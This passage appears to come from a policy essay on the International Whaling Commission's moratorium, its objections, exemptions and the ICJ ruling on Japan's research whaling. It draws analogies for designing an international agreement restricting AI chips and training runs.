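Supporters of the moratorium could point to decades of failed quotas. The Commission used to set one total for the Antarctic in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted as two fin whales or six sei whales. Crews hunted the largest species first and moved to the next as each became scarce. Soviet fleets also secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported, so scientists were calculating limits from false figures. A limit of zero is easier to police because inspectors don't need to count the catch to know someone has broken it.

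Whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* shows recorded catches falling from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023. *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), by the campaign group EIA, credits the moratorium with saving several species from extinction, and *IWC70*, by the campaign group OceanCare, calls the recovery of some populations proof of its success. Humpbacks are the best-known example, and some 50,000 now migrate to feeding grounds in Antarctica, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). But the Commission had already banned commercial hunting of southern humpbacks in 1963, so their recovery does little to show whether a ban on hunting every species was necessary.

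Whaling states argued that the moratorium went against the treaty. The treaty's preamble lists the "orderly development of the whaling industry" as an aim, and changes to the Schedule must be based on scientific findings. The ban covered abundant stocks as well as depleted ones, and the Commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended it. Supporters replied that nobody knew enough about the stocks to set a safe limit. This uncertainty was a good reason to stop whaling if a mistaken quota could wipe out a species and a mistaken ban would only cost whalers some income. The argument became weaker as scientists learned more about the stocks.

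The Scientific Committee then developed a safer way to set quotas. Its Revised Management Procedure calculates a catch limit from past catches and population surveys, allows for errors in both, and sets the limit at zero for any stock below 54% of its original size. The committee tested the method in hundred-year simulations of whale populations and recommended it unanimously. When the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest.

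The Commission approved the method in 1994 but never put it into the Schedule, according to the *2013 International Whaling Commission fact sheet* (2013). Members first wanted rules on inspection and enforcement, and talks on those rules reached an impasse in 2006. Insisting on inspection was reasonable after the Soviet deception, but governments that opposed all whaling had little reason to compromise on the details, because the limit would stay at zero until members agreed. Chip signers could likewise agree on a safety test for unlocking and then argue indefinitely about who should run it.

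### Objections, a reservation and an exit

A government that objects to a Schedule change within 90 days isn't bound by it, and one objection gives other governments more time to object. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened Japan's access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. In *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), the International Whaling Commission called on Norway to stop, as it had in three earlier resolutions, and complained that Norway had raised its quota again.

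Iceland had not objected to the moratorium in time, so it left the Commission in 1992 and later tried to return with a reservation exempting it. Members disagreed about whether they had the power to rule on the reservation, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting*. In May 2002 they upheld their refusal to accept it by 25 votes to 20, Just Food reported. That October they readmitted Iceland by 19 votes to 18, and eighteen governments lodged formal objections to its reservation. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

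Lifting the moratorium for everyone would have taken 28 of those 37 votes, but 19 were enough to exempt one country. A chip regime would have the same weakness if a simple majority could admit a state on special terms. Admitting a state on terms that exempt its chips from a restriction should need as many signatures as loosening that restriction for everyone.

In 2010 the Commission's leaders proposed a compromise. It would have given Japan, Norway and Iceland limited commercial quotas for ten years, totaling less than their existing catch, and the Commission would have regained control over all whaling. Many opponents of whaling rejected any legal commercial catch. The California Coastal Commission, a state agency, passed a resolution against the plan, *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010). The members could not agree, so the ban stayed in place and the three countries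 went on setting their own limits.

Japan tried to change the voting rule in 2018. Its package would have allowed hunting of abundant species and let a simple majority change the Schedule if the relevant committee had already reached consensus. Japan argued that this would also make sanctuaries easier to create. Opponents saw the package as a way to bring back commercial whaling, and it was defeated 41 votes to 27. Japan then announced that it would leave the commission. Since July 2019 it has hunted commercially in its own waters and stayed out of the Antarctic.

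EIA counts more than 44,000 whales killed by the three countries between 1986 and August 2024, or about 1,200 a year. The average in the twentieth century was 29,000 a year. Whaling has therefore been much lower under the moratorium, even though the most determined whaling states escaped it. Iceland may soon stop voluntarily, because its government plans to submit a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026).

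### Research permits that each state issued to itself

The treaty also exempts whaling "for purposes of scientific research". Each government issues its own research permits and decides how many whales they cover. The Scientific Committee can comment on a permit but can't block it, and the permit holder may sell the meat. A state could therefore reclassify a hunt that needed three-quarters of the Commission's votes as research, which needed only the state's own approval.

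Japan began issuing such permits for the Antarctic in 1987, soon after it gave up its objection. Its first programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. The second, JARPA II, started in 2005, before the Scientific Committee had finished reviewing the first. It had no end date and an annual target of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010, and the court ruled against JARPA II in March 2014 by twelve votes to four. According to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), whether a hunt is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The judges asked two questions:

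1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. If it kills whales, are its design and implementation reasonable in relation to its stated objectives?

For the second question, they looked at how the programme chose its sample sizes, whether it had considered non-lethal methods, how its catches compared with its targets, how long it would run, what it had published and whether it worked with related projects. They did not judge whether the research was important or try to prove that officials had a hidden motive. A programme could sell the meat and still qualify, but a state could not fund the research by killing more whales than the research needed.

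JARPA II satisfied the judges on the first question but not the second. They found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. Japan also did not convincingly explain why the minke target was about twice that of the first programme. The fleet killed far fewer whales than planned, with no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales taken in seven seasons, yet Japan kept its targets and maintained that it could still meet its objectives. The fleet had killed about 3,600 minke whales by then, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers.

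The court ordered Japan to revoke the programme's permits. Japan said it would comply, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014). But as Payne's *Australia v. Japan* (2014) pointed out, the ruling didn't cover Japan's North Pacific hunt or forbid future research whaling. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. In October 2015 it withdrew disputes over marine life from the court's jurisdiction, and that December its fleet returned under a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. The hunt continued until Japan left the Commission.

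The court's test could help reviewers judge exemptions from restrictions on AI chips. Suppose a laboratory asks to exceed the training cap for safety research. Reviewers could ask whether the planned run is larger than the research question requires, and whether the laboratory has tried smaller models. They wouldn't have to prove that the laboratory is lying about its aims. They would need to decide before the run starts, because court cases can be slow. The whaling case took nearly four years, and Japan had been issuing Antarctic permits for 23 years before Australia filed it. Japan's new programme also suggests that a ruling against one exemption isn't enough if the same state can grant the next one.

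### A chip regime without objections or exit

Governments can opt out of the whaling moratorium, but there is a strong reason not to let them opt out of chip restrictions. Norway's exemption lets its crews kill a limited number of whales, and the ban still protects whales from everyone else. A single exempt laboratory, however, could train the model that the chip restrictions were meant to prevent.

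But the exemptions also made the moratorium easier to accept. Norway could keep whaling without winning a vote, and Japan could leave by giving six months' notice. The moratorium passed with only one vote to spare, so it might have failed if governments had known nobody could opt out. In a chip agreement without such exemptions, states that expected to lose votes would have even more reason to demand a veto or refuse to buy the chips.

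An expiry date could replace some of the flexibility that objections gave, but its effect would depend on who could renew the restriction. If the moratorium had needed a three-quarters vote to continue past 1990, nine votes out of 32 could have ended it, only two more than had opposed it in 1982. Renewal by simple majority would be less one-sided, but a single vote could decide it. If members had voted on renewal as they did on the 2006 and 2018 resolutions, renewal would have failed by 33 votes to 32 in 2006 and passed easily in 2018.

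The outcome of a renewal vote would matter less if the restriction gave way to something between a ban and no limits. The moratorium could have given way to quotas calculated by the Scientific Committee's method once inspections were in place. Chips could similarly fall back to a baseline ruleset, or automatically unlock a use once it passed a test that the signers had approved along with the restriction. The signers would have to agree on the test, and on who runs it, before they knew which side it would favour.

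The Commission has already tried something similar with its quotas for indigenous hunters, which used to expire after a few years unless a three-quarters majority renewed them. In 2002 Japan, whose own request for a coastal quota had failed, and its allies blocked the quota for native communities in Alaska and Russia. The Commission restored it at a special meeting five months later. In 2018 members agreed that from 2026 these quotas would continue for six years at a time without a new vote on the numbers, provided that the Scientific Committee advises that they won't harm the stock, the hunting country doesn't ask for a change, and the Commission confirms that the hunt is continuing as before. Chip signers could renew licences for hospitals and other routine users in the same way, so that nobody could use those licences as leverage in a dispute about frontier research.
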